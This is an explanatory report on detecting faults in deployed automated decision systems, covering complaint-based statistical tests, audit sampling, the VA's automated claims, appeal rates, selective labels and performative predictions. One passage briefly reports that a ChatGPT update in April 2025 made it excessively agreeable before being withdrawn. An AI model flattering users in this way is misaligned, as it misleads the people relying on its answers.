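Let μ₀ be a group's share of everyone the system handled, and μ its share of complaints. The investigator chooses a factor β (beta) and tests two hypotheses for each group:

- null hypothesis: μ < β × μ₀
- alternative: μ > β × μ₀

The groups can overlap, and they need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues mention batches of a medicine, and a legal-aid organization could group people by the form they filled in or the month of the decision.

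In the running example, the faulty data source supplies 100 cases a day, 5% of the agency's total. The agency denies 29.6 of these cases a day and 257.6 cases overall. If everyone denied is equally likely to appeal, the source accounts for 11.5% of appeals, 2.3 times its share of cases.

The simplest version of the test counts each group's complaints as they arrive. After t complaints, it flags a group whose count reaches

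t × β × μ₀ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(K × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

The first term is the expected count for a group whose share of complaints is exactly β times its share of cases. The second allows for chance variation and repeated checking. K is the number of groups, and α is the permitted chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. Including K in the formula applies the Bonferroni correction.

C can be either 1/2 or √(βμ₀ × (1 − βμ₀)). Using 1/2 guarantees the false alarm rate for any number of complaints. The second value gives a smaller allowance and a faster test, but the guarantee then holds only approximately, and only when there are many complaints.

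A third version uses a betting test. A gambler starts with £1, and each complaint multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ × (x − βμ₀), where λ is the stake and x is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 if not. The test flags the group when the money reaches £K/α.

Suppose a legal-aid group sees every appeal in the running example and tests 50 groups, with β at 1.5 and α at 10%.

| Test | Appeals needed | Days |
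|---|---|---|
| Betting, with the best stake from the start | 620 | 21 |
| Running count, approximate guarantee | 1,010 | 34 |
| Running count, full guarantee | 3,730 | 126 |

A gambler who has to learn the best stake needs more appeals than the table shows. Testing 50 groups instead of one raises the number of appeals the approximate count needs from about 650 to 1,010. The choice of β matters more than the number of groups. With β at 2, close to the true ratio of 2.3, even the ideal bet needs about 5,250 appeals, or almost six months of appeals.

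These figures assume that counting starts on the day of the fault. After 100 fault-free days, the source's count would be about 69 below the β × μ₀ line, and it would take 58 days after the fault began just to return to that line. Starting a new count every month limits this delay, but the investigator must then account for running several tests.

### From over-representation to relative risk

Relative risk is a group's rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone. To get from complaints to relative risk, Dai and colleagues start from the fact that a group with 10% of cases and 17.5% of complaints must complain 1.75 times as often as average. A complaint rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of complaints per harm. Therefore

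μ / μ₀ = relative risk × (group's complaints per harm / overall complaints per harm)

If the ratio in brackets is at most b, and the test has established that μ / μ₀ is at least β, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average. If b could be as high as 1.75, the same complaints would be consistent with no extra harm. The number of complaints per harm includes complaints from people the system treated correctly, so b must also allow for groups that make mistaken complaints more often.

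The investigator can't estimate b from the complaints, which prove very little without some limit on b. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) refers to bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported cases grows. Suppose one harmed person in ten complains, no complaint is mistaken, and 30% of complaints come from one group. That group's share of all harmed people could be anything from 3% to 93%, depending on how many of the people who didn't complain belong to it.

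Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the absolute rate of harm. Suppose a group's complaint rate is 1.5 times the population average. If its unharmed members complain at the average rate and its harmed members at twice that rate, then half the group was harmed. This calculation requires assuming both rates, which are rarely known.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. Patients can report side effects, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers replayed the 2021 myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, testing 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, with α set to 10%.

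Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports each test needed to flag them and the date it would have done so.

| β | Running count, approximate | Betting | Running count, full guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 (22 February) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) |
| 3 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |

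Between 8 and 30 May, the tests with β set to 2 flagged boys aged 12 to 17. Most of that group became eligible late because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. Studies published later in 2021 and in 2022 confirmed that young men were most at risk.

The experiment benefits from hindsight, because it looked only at myocarditis. In February 2021, an analyst would have had to check many possible side effects. Testing 1,000 of them in each of the 29 groups would raise the betting test's threshold from £290 to £290,000, and reaching it would take roughly 2.2 times as many reports. The alarm might have come in late April, which is still early enough to be useful.

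The population shares were partly estimates because the vaccination data gave separate totals by age and by sex. The researchers multiplied the two shares to estimate the number of young men. They also assumed that every report is a random draw from the same mix, but the order of the reports suggests otherwise. When the reports were randomly reordered 100 times, the fully guaranteed count flagged a group within the first 100 reports in only about 20 of the reorderings. In the real order, it flagged one after 69 reports. Young men were probably more over-represented in the early reports than in later ones.

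### Mortgage refusals with simulated complaints

The second experiment used real lending decisions and invented complaints. The journalists Martinez and Kirchner had found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues divided about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined the harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning low debts relative to income.

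No complaints about these refusals existed, so the researchers simulated three patterns of complaints. In the first, the share of refused applicants who complain falls from 90% among those with healthy ratios to 10% among those with the worst. In the second, every refused applicant complains. The third reverses the first, so people with the weakest finances complain most. The table shows the average number of complaints the betting test needed before it flagged any group.

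| Who complains most | β = 1.2 | β = 1.4 | β = 1.6 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy ratios | 638 | 1,542 | 4,157 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1,073 | 2,714 | 9,977 |
| People with the worst ratios | 403 | 718 | 1,688 | 4,629 |

In the hardest case, at top right, one of the 100 simulated runs hadn't flagged any group after 40,000 complaints. The fully guaranteed count was slower throughout and never flagged a group in that case. The approximate count was much faster, needing 69 complaints when everyone complained and β was 1.2, but the groups it flagged had usually suffered less harm. Since an investigator can validly repeat these tests with a higher β, Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low value.

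The groups that the betting test flagged first had average relative risks of 1.65 to 1.98, even when the complaints came mostly from the wrong people. These averages are far above the minimum guaranteed by the formula. In the third pattern, the group most prone to complain made 2.7 times the average number of complaints per harm, so a β of 1.2 guarantees a relative risk of only 1.2 / 2.7, or 0.44, but the actual average was 1.65. These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset and three invented patterns.

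Another weakness is that the measure of harm rises when more of a group is financially healthy, because it divides refusals of healthy applicants by all applicants in the group. If lenders refuse 10% of healthy applicants in every group, a group in which 60% are healthy has a harm rate of 6%, and one in which 30% are healthy has a rate of 3%. The first group's relative risk would be twice the second's, even though the lenders treated both alike.

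### Two US databases built for different purposes

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first posted June 2025) places the test in a wider scheme, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain results trigger action. The administrator can be the system's owner, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider. An owner can correct a fault directly but may ignore or conceal it, while an outsider has to rely on publicity or legal pressure.

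VAERS fits this description, because officials monitor it for side effects reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. The complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was designed mainly to resolve individual cases. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. According to the 2026 paper, no enforcement action or legislation is known to have come from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in them.

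Federal investigators and regulators have also used CFPB complaints to spot wider problems, according to Jacobs (2026) in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, and Jacobs has often used them in investigative reporting. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists assessing risk at companies and prioritising the agency's work among the uses of the data. But looking for patterns is routine at VAERS, where an unusual number of similar reports is itself a reason to investigate. A company can answer every CFPB complaint on time without anyone comparing the complaints.

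Outsiders have had less to compare since 14 August 2026, when the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts, arguing that they were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. It moved the older accounts to its freedom-of-information reading room. Erie Meyer, who helped design the complaint database, described it and the accounts as "the earliest warning system we have" in a statement published by Protect Borrowers. As with appeals, the reasons people give can reveal a shared fault that doesn't show up in the number of complaints.

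### Unequal willingness to complain

Reporting bias is the difference between the people who report a harm and the people who suffer it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this bias in public databases of AI failures, where a harm, like a complaint, must pass through a series of steps before it is recorded. Sudden, dramatic harms to well-resourced English speakers are the most likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear.

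This kind of bias can hide a fault completely. If people in the faulty cohort from the running example appeal half as often as everyone else, their share of appeals falls from 11.5% to 6.1%. That is only 1.2 times their share of cases, so a test with β set to 1.5 would flag them only by chance, however long it ran.

Testing complaints against population can also produce a false lead. In 2025, the CFPB received 517,731 complaints from Georgia and 1,393 from Vermont, the states with the highest and lowest rates per head. Georgia has 3.2% of the US population and sent 7.8% of the complaints, so a test with β set to 2 would flag it. Per head, Georgians sent about 2.6 times as many mortgage complaints as Vermonters, but 29 times as many about credit reporting. Much of that 29-fold difference probably comes from who files complaints, though Georgians may well have more trouble with their credit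 records too.

### Bursts, campaigns and false complaints

Publicity can suddenly change a group's willingness to complain. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and files 30 of 300 complaints. A post in an online forum then prompts 60 more members to complain, raising the group's share to 25%. The statistical guarantee covers only chance variation, not this change in behaviour. The investigator can repeat the test without complaints filed after the post, or compare complaints by the date of the original decision. If the post only encouraged people to come forward, the new complaints should cover old decisions as well as recent ones.

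Some faults also attract more publicity than others. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Users posted examples online, which were easy to produce and often funny, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out that a fault affecting only a small group may never become widely known in this way.

A change in procedure can have a similar effect. On 4 February 2026, the CFPB began warning people not to submit a credit-reporting complaint unless they had first disputed the error with the credit bureau, according to NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group. Complaints from before and after that date therefore come from different sets of people.

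Organised complaints are harder to deal with. Complaints to the CFPB rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, and 88% of the 2025 complaints were about credit reporting. The CFPB attributes the increase partly to credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools, and said in June 2026 that it could not rely on the data to reflect consumers' actual experiences.

A small number of false complaints can make the test flag a group wrongly. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants and has sent 50 of 1,000 complaints. With 50 groups and β at 1.5, about 72 invented complaints would make the approximate count flag the group. Requiring people to verify their identity makes this harder, but may also discourage some people with real grievances.

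An investigator also cannot rely on companies alone to identify false complaints. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, and one credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns. The three national bureaus also reported providing non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, in 2.1 million cases, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Many complaints therefore seem to have had some basis, though the CFPB found that companies defined this kind of relief differently.

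Deleting complaints with similar wording is risky too. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, while consumers increasingly draft their complaints with ChatGPT. People harmed by the same fault also tell similar stories, so deleting their complaints could remove the pattern an investigator is looking for. It would be safer to count each person once and run the test with and without the suspicious complaints.

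### When the population shares are unknown

An error in μ₀ distorts the result. If an investigator believes a group makes up 5% of applicants and the true figure is 7%, the group will appear over-represented by a factor of 1.4 even when nothing is wrong. The shares can also change over time, as they did when vaccination opened to younger people. Dai and colleagues say their tests can be adapted to changing shares, but the investigator still needs the new figures.

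Over-representation is hard to test for in the CFPB's complaint data. People gave their age in only 10% of complaints in 2025, and those who did may not be typical. State populations are also a poor substitute for the number of people in each state who hold a particular company's loans.

Drug-safety researchers have a method that requires no population figures. *SurVigilance* (2025), a paper on software for collecting side-effect reports, lists the proportional reporting ratio among the established techniques. It compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix for other drugs. Applied to complaints, it would be

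ratio = (share of the group's complaints that cite a problem) / (share of everyone else's complaints that cite it)

Suppose 60 of 200 complaints from older applicants concern missing documents, compared with 80 of 800 from everyone else. The shares are 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3. The ratio would be the same if older applicants complained twice as often about everything, so it would not reveal a fault that increased all their complaints in proportion. It could also rise merely because older applicants had stopped complaining about something else.

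### Faults that leave the shares unchanged

A fault that harms every group equally does not change any group's share of complaints, and it may also leave the gaps in denial rates unchanged. The same happens when the fault harms only certain people, but they are spread evenly across the groups the investigator has chosen.

A group that makes up 60% of applicants can be over-represented among complaints by a factor of at most 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, because it can't account for more than 100% of them. A test with β at 2 could not flag this group even if its members made every complaint, so the investigator has to use a lower β. If a fault affects everyone, the only sign in the complaints may be a rise in their total number, which publicity can also cause.

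## Checking whether the flagged decisions were wrong

An alarm on a cohort, or an excess of complaints from a group, doesn't show which decisions were wrong. In the running example, the system denies an average of 29.6 of the cohort's 100 cases a day, and 12 of those denials are correct. An agency that reversed all the denials would pay 12 people a day who don't qualify. A normal denial rate doesn't prove that decisions were right either, because a system can deny 12 people in 100 and pick the wrong 12. The agency has to work out what the right decisions were, and it can do so by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases again, studying successful appeals, or recalculating stored cases.

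### How many decisions to review

For an audit sample, an agency draws decisions at random and has a qualified reviewer decide them again. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n sampled cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if reviewers find no errors in n cases, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 100 cases puts it below 3%, and a clean sample of 300 puts it below 1%. Getting down to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases. If the reviewers find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two errors it is about 6.3/n.

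The rule of three works even when errors share a cause, as long as the agency draws each case separately from the whole period. If it takes all 300 cases from one Monday, a clean result can't rule out a fault that began on Tuesday. Reviewers also miss errors, and if they catch only four in five, the upper limit on the error rate for a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. They should catch more if the agency hides the original decision from them, since they might otherwise defer to it.

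The source of the sample also matters. The table shows what would happen if the example agency reviewed ten cases from a month when the fault was present.

| Ten cases drawn from | Share that are wrong | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.9% | 92% |
| All denials | 6.8% | 49% |
| Denials in the flagged cohort | 59% | About 1 in 8,000 |

Reviewing only denials is quicker, but it can't reveal people whom the system wrongly approved.

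Stratified sampling lets an agency review a larger share of suspicious cases and still estimate the error rate for the whole system. The agency divides its cases into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It then weights each sample's error rate by the stratum's share of all cases, as in the standardised denial rate.

Suppose the agency reviews 50 cases from the flagged cohort, which has 5% of all cases, and 50 from the rest. It finds nine errors in the cohort and none elsewhere. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all cases gives an estimated overall error rate of 0.05 × 18% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.9%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 9%. Finding no errors in 50 cases outside the cohort shows only that the error rate there is below about 6%, so the agency can't yet say that the problem is confined to the cohort.

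### Automated death benefits for veterans' survivors

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of people who died from an injury or illness connected with military service. Since May 2020, software has decided some claims for this benefit. It reads scanned applications and death certificates and applies fixed rules. If a claim satisfies every rule, the software can grant it, authorise the payment and produce the letter without human involvement. It passes all other claims to staff.

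The software never denied a claim, so a denial-rate alarm could not have detected its faults. Complaints would also have been a weak signal, since people who are overpaid have little reason to appeal. An alarm on the share of claims passed to staff might have caught a sudden change, but not a rule that was wrong from the start.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) found faults in decisions on claims granted from September 2023 to August 2024. Early tests had suggested more errors where high blood pressure contributed to the death, so the auditors put those 1,003 decisions in one stratum and the other 7,485 in another, then reviewed 80 from each. Some of the sampled decisions fell outside the review's scope, so the auditors estimated that about 8,100 of the 8,488 decisions were in scope.

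| Defect | Decisions in the sample | Estimate for all decisions | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not properly listed | 160 of 160 | 8,119 | At least 7,969 |
| Letter omitted findings in the claimant's favour | 145 of 160 | 7,166 | At least 7,020 |
| Wrong payment | 9 of 160 | 418 | 124 to 713 |

The first row applies the rule of three to the share of decisions without the defect. If all 160 sampled decisions are defective, that share is below about 3/160, or 1.9%, so at least about 7,970 decisions are defective.

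The payment figure is much less certain. Each sampled decision in the larger stratum represents about 89 others, so one more error there would have raised the estimate by about a fifth. The auditors therefore reported a lower limit of 189 decisions, or "at least 2 percent", although their best estimate was about 5%. They also reported at least $2.7 million in improper payments, including both overpayments and underpayments, with a best estimate of $6.7 million. The software's errors included granting benefits for a death unrelated to military service, failing to verify that the claimant was eligible, setting the wrong start date, and leaving out an allowance for survivors who need a carer.

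The auditors found enough evidence to support most of the grants, so a decision could break the rules on explanation and still reach the right result. Nearly every decision in this sample was wrong by one definition and about one in 20 by another, so an agency needs to define "wrong" before it starts an audit.

VA had been running its own quality checks, but its checklist for automated claims was weaker than the one for claims decided by staff. Reviewers mainly checked whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. They did not check whether the decision or letter contained everything the law requires. VA replied that the two checklists should never be identical, because the one for staff is designed to catch human variation, which rule-based software doesn't have. That is a reasonable argument for reviewing fewer automated cases but a poor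 one for checking less in each, because the evidence defect was in all 160 decisions and anyone who checked a single file against the law could have found it. An analyst reported the defect in April 2020, but staff closed the report that month because they concluded that the decision and the letter together listed enough.

VA also maintained that its automated decisions met all legal requirements, though its own staff had agreed in 2025 with the auditors' findings on evidence and letters. It objected that the review did not explain why claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The VA Office of Inspector General answered that it had never concluded they were. The published estimates support that answer. They imply five wrong payments among the 80 blood-pressure cases and four among the other 80, a difference that chance could easily produce. The auditors checked 20 more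 decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. VA planned to correct the letters on a new platform by the end of October 2026.

### Accuracy in veterans' disability claims

For disability claims, VA's main automated tool, Automated Decision Support, gathers evidence from a veteran's records and summarises it for the employee who makes the decision. According to U.S. Medicine, a VA official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That statement doesn't cover survivors' claims, some of which the software grants by itself.

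An employee who relies on an incomplete summary can still make a wrong decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* examined an early project that collected blood-pressure readings for staff. Fox News reported that incomplete data from the software had led to several incorrect decisions. According to The War Horse, a military news site, VA later improved the system, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

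VA's accuracy rate depends on whether it counts individual medical issues or whole claims. At a hearing in April 2026, officials cited a rate of 94%, but a congressman pointed out that this was for individual issues and that only 83.31% of whole claims were correct, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. The two figures are compatible. If a claim contains three issues, each with an independent 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.94³, or 83%. The issue-level rate is better for finding faults because, as one official argued, it shows more precisely where they are, but the claim-level rate is closer to what a veteran experiences. VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims between October 2025 and 22 March 2026, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. At 83.31% accuracy, about 237,000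 of them would contain at least one error.

These figures don't show whether automation has helped. VA says AI-assisted tools raised accuracy, according to GovCIO, but the figures combine claims processed with and without the tools. VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and accuracy may have risen as they gained experience. Issue-level accuracy was about 97% in early 2022 and is still below VA's 98% target.

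Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported a congresswoman's account that staff said claims technology was producing incorrect information. In November, Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported employees' accounts of an automated tool whose mistakes could delay or deny benefits. These accounts are good evidence that the tools make mistakes, but they can't establish how often.

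VA could measure this with audits it already does. Every month, specialists evaluate employees by reviewing three to five random claims from each. Sorting the same reviews by medical condition and tool version would test the software as well. The tool covers more than 170 diagnostic codes. If 17,000 reviewed issues were spread evenly across 170 of them, each code would have 100, enough to show that a code with no errors in its sample had an error rate below 3%. A single condition can account for many errors. Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment*, reports that VA made at least one error in each of 17,900 cases over a year. That count alone doesn't show whether staff or software caused the errors.

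### What an overturn rate can prove

Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told The War Horse that VA's internal reviews are like police officers investigating themselves. He would instead measure how many appeals succeed or are sent back for another review. Appeals offer an independent check, but most people never file one.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, and v the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every appeal is decided correctly. The share of wrong denials is then lowest if every unappealed denial was correct, and highest if every one of them was wrong.

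lowest share wrong = a × v

highest share wrong = a × v + (1 − a)

For the skilled nursing requests described earlier, a was 18% and v was 95%. The lowest possible share is 0.18 × 0.95, or 17.1%, and the highest is 17.1% + 82%, or 99.1%. The gap between the limits is always 1 − a, so a change in the overturn rate shifts both limits equally.

Auditing a random sample of 100 denials that nobody appealed can narrow the range from 82 points to about 15. Suppose reviewers find that 30 of the 100 were wrong. The error rate among unappealed denials is then about 30%, give or take 9 points. Overall, 0.171 + 0.82 × 0.30, or 42%, of denials were wrong, with a range of 34% to 49%. Unappealed denials are worth checking because many may be wrong, as in Michigan, where the state re-reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed most of them.

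A reversal often doesn't prove that the denial was wrong. AHIP, the insurers' association, argued that an insurer may deny an incomplete request and approve it when the missing documents arrive. If half of the successful appeals succeeded because of new documents, the lower limit would fall from 17.1% to 8.6%. An insurer may also reverse a correct denial because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. A reviewer who trusts the software too much may uphold a wrong denial, so the upper limit isn't certain either.

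Dates can help separate these explanations. The denial may have been reasonable if the decisive document arrived afterward, but if the document was already in the file, the system or an employee overlooked it. When hundreds of people leave out the same document, the agency should also check whether its form asked for it.

In a VA higher-level review, a senior reviewer reconsiders the same evidence, while a supplemental claim requires new evidence, so a reversal in a higher-level review is better evidence of an error than one after a supplemental claim. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026) reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews has doubled since January 2025. But a queue can also grow because VA decides more claims or completes reviews more slowly, and VA says its appeal rate has stayed at about 11%. The share of higher-level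 reviews that end in a reversal would be more informative than the number pending.

### Replaying stored cases

An agency can also rerun old cases through an earlier version of its software, or through a separate calculation, and see which results change. Unlike an audit sample, which estimates how many decisions were wrong, a rerun can cover every case and produce a list of the people affected.

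A replay can miss errors made before the point where it starts. In the running example, the software misreads incomes. If the agency replays the cases using the stored incomes, every version will deny the same people, because every version starts from the same wrong figures.

| Where the replay starts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The values the system read | A wrong rule or a faulty model update |
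| The original documents | A component that misreads documents |
| Fresh records from the outside source | A data feed that supplied wrong figures |

The agency must apply the law as it stood on the date of each decision, or it will count decisions as wrong when only the rules have changed.

To find a fault that both versions share, the agency needs someone to calculate the result from the law without looking at the existing program. In the Robodebt example, adding up the student's payslips fortnight by fortnight would have given a debt of zero instead of $1,300.

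A changed result also doesn't show which version was right. In the running example, replaying a month's 60,000 cases from the original documents would change about 528 results. Reviewers could check a few dozen of these to confirm that the new component was at fault. They should also sample the 59,472 cases on which the versions agree, because both could be wrong. Even if reviewers found no errors in a sample of 300, up to about 595 of those decisions could still be wrong, which is more than the number the replay changed.

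Replays are harder to interpret when a language model makes the decisions, because it may decide the same case differently each time. If a model changes 3% of its decisions on a second run, a replay of 60,000 cases will produce 1,800 differences even when nothing is wrong. The agency should first run the old version twice to measure this variation, which it can do only if the supplier still offers that version. VA is exploring generative AI for tasks that include preliminary decisions on disability claims. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, warns that the opacity of such systems could limit VA's ability to detect errors. An audit sample avoids part of this problem because reviewers don't need to understand how the software reached its answer.

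### When a refusal hides the answer

A benefits reviewer can often tell from the file whether a decision was right, because eligibility depends on facts that exist whatever the agency decides. But when a lender refuses a loan, no one can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model tries to predict. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if the person is accepted. Eligibility for a benefit is the first kind, and repayment is the second.

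Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those approved default. Of the 200 it refused, perhaps ten would have defaulted, or perhaps 100. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, so it can't tell how many good customers it turned away. Bail decisions raise the same problem, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved borrowers misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for all applicants.

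Retraining on approved cases can reinforce a model's mistakes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a simple example, which we describe here in terms of loans. There are two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. The lender's first model refuses one kind, which makes up 90% of applicants. The lender then sees repayments only from the other 10%, so it has no data showing that the refusals were wrong. Each round of retraining makes the model more confident in the distinction between the two kinds, even though it doesn't predict repayment.

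Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them within stated limits, such as a 40% to 90% chance of repaying. They prove that each retrained model then stays within a bounded distance of the model that complete data would produce. In their lending simulations, the method gave results close to those of training with every outcome known. Someone has to supply the limits, and the bound is useful only if they are correct and reasonably narrow.

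A lender might instead compare refused applicants with approved ones whose records look the same. This fails if the loan officer noticed something that isn't in the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may support only a range of answers. Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and evaluates a model separately on known outcomes and on the experts' estimates. Keeping the two separate is wise because the experts may make the same mistakes as the model.

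### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome that would have tested it, an effect researchers call performativity. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted, a doctor may arrange a follow-up appointment that keeps the patient well. The prediction then looks wrong because the doctor acted on it. Acting on a prediction can also help it come true, as when a lender charges risky borrowers more interest and makes them more likely to default.

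When doctors treat most high-risk patients, monitoring only the untreated leaves few high-risk patients in the sample, so a rise in their risk can be hard to detect. Suppose a model labels 200 of every 1,000 patients high-risk, with a 50% chance of readmission, and the other 800 low-risk, with a 10% chance. Doctors treat 180 of the high-risk patients and none of the others. If the true risk for untreated high-risk patients then rises to 70%, expected readmissions among all 820 untreated patients rise only from 90 to 94, or 0.46 standard deviations. It would take about 43,000 patients, treated and untreated, for the excess to reach three standard deviations. Among the 20 untreated high-risk patients alone, expected readmissions rise from 10 to 14, or 1.8 standard deviations, and a total of about 2,800 patients would be enough.

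Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, recommend this kind of comparison among patients with similar predicted risk. They warn that tracking an overall error rate without allowing for treatment can significantly delay detection. It can also cause false alarms, as it did in one simulation when doctors began to follow the model more closely. Their method requires either that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it, or that any bias from that choice stays constant over time. In their simulations, faults generally took longer to detect when doctors trusted the model more, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated.

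A companion study, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), qualifies the claim about delay. It simulated 12 kinds of deterioration in a readmission model. Monitoring that ignored the model's influence was the fastest method when the change affected every patient, but could be among the slowest when the change affected only some. An agency that ignores this influence therefore can't know how long its monitoring will take to raise an alarm.

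Later work tries to detect whether predictions influence outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing for this before a model exists, by assigning predictions to cases at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes a method for live data that tries to distinguish changes a model has caused from changes with outside causes. Another approach is to use a substitute for the missing outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Staff can then inspect the disagreements, though the extracted diagnoses may themselves be wrong.

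### Approving or reviewing at random

A lender can test its refusals most directly by approving some of the refused applicants at random. Suppose it earns £600 on a loan that is repaid and loses £4,000 on one that defaults. It makes money as long as fewer than 13% of borrowers default (600 / 4,600). It approves 100 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject, and 30 of them default. The lender loses £120,000 on those 30 and earns £42,000 on the other 70, a net cost of £78,000. In return, it learns that the default rate among rejected applicants is about 30%, give or take 9 points, so on average the refusals were commercially justified.

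The 30 borrowers who default are also harmed, because they are left with debt and damaged credit records. The lender could limit this harm by making smaller loans or by approving only people just below the cut-off, but with the second option it would learn nothing about those further down.

Random decisions are harder to defend when the stakes are higher. Releasing defendants at random could endanger other people, and detaining them at random would be indefensible. A hospital could keep some patients outside a model's influence so that their outcomes remain a fair test of the model, but doctors would have to ignore warnings that might help those patients. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical constraints can restrict the use of such groups. Random treatment can also slow detection. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it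 sped up detection when the change affected the treatment doctors seldom chose, but slowed it when the change affected the usual treatment.

A benefits agency has little need to experiment in this way, and usually no power to pay people whom the law excludes. It can instead review randomly chosen decisions, which takes staff time but doesn't withhold benefits from anyone who qualifies. If a review takes 45 minutes, one person can check ten random denials a day. In the running example, that person would find the first wrongly refused applicant after about 15 files on average, on the second day of the fault, and the second after about 29, on the third day. The CUSUM on the system-wide denial rate took about eight days to detect the fault. The comparison assumes that the reviewer recognises a misread income on sight and that the system makes no other errors. In practice, a reviewer will also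 find unrelated mistakes, and must record the cause of each one to notice when two have the same cause.

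## From an alarm to a pause, a review and repayment

In the running example, the fault causes another 17.6 wrong refusals every day until somebody stops it. An agency that finds such a fault has to prevent further wrong refusals and correct the earlier ones, most of which nobody has appealed.

### The order of work

Analysts should first confirm that the rise is real. A data feed may have sent the same records twice, or a colleague may have started counting withdrawn applications as refusals. Checking 20 of the day's refusals against the letters that went out takes an hour or two and rules out most errors of this kind.

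Next, staff look for the shared cause. They can usually narrow the search by comparing the cohort with its neighbours and replaying a few cases. The agency can act before it has a full explanation. Once staff know that the excess refusals all involve one data source, they can hold those refusals even if nobody yet knows why the software misreads the figures.

The agency can stop the harm without switching off the whole system. It can go back to the previous software version, pass the cohort's cases to staff, or let the software keep approving people while staff check its refusals. The last option spares most eligible applicants a delay, and anyone already on the benefit keeps receiving it. The agency should then count the cohort's automatic refusals every day, because there will be none if the pause works.

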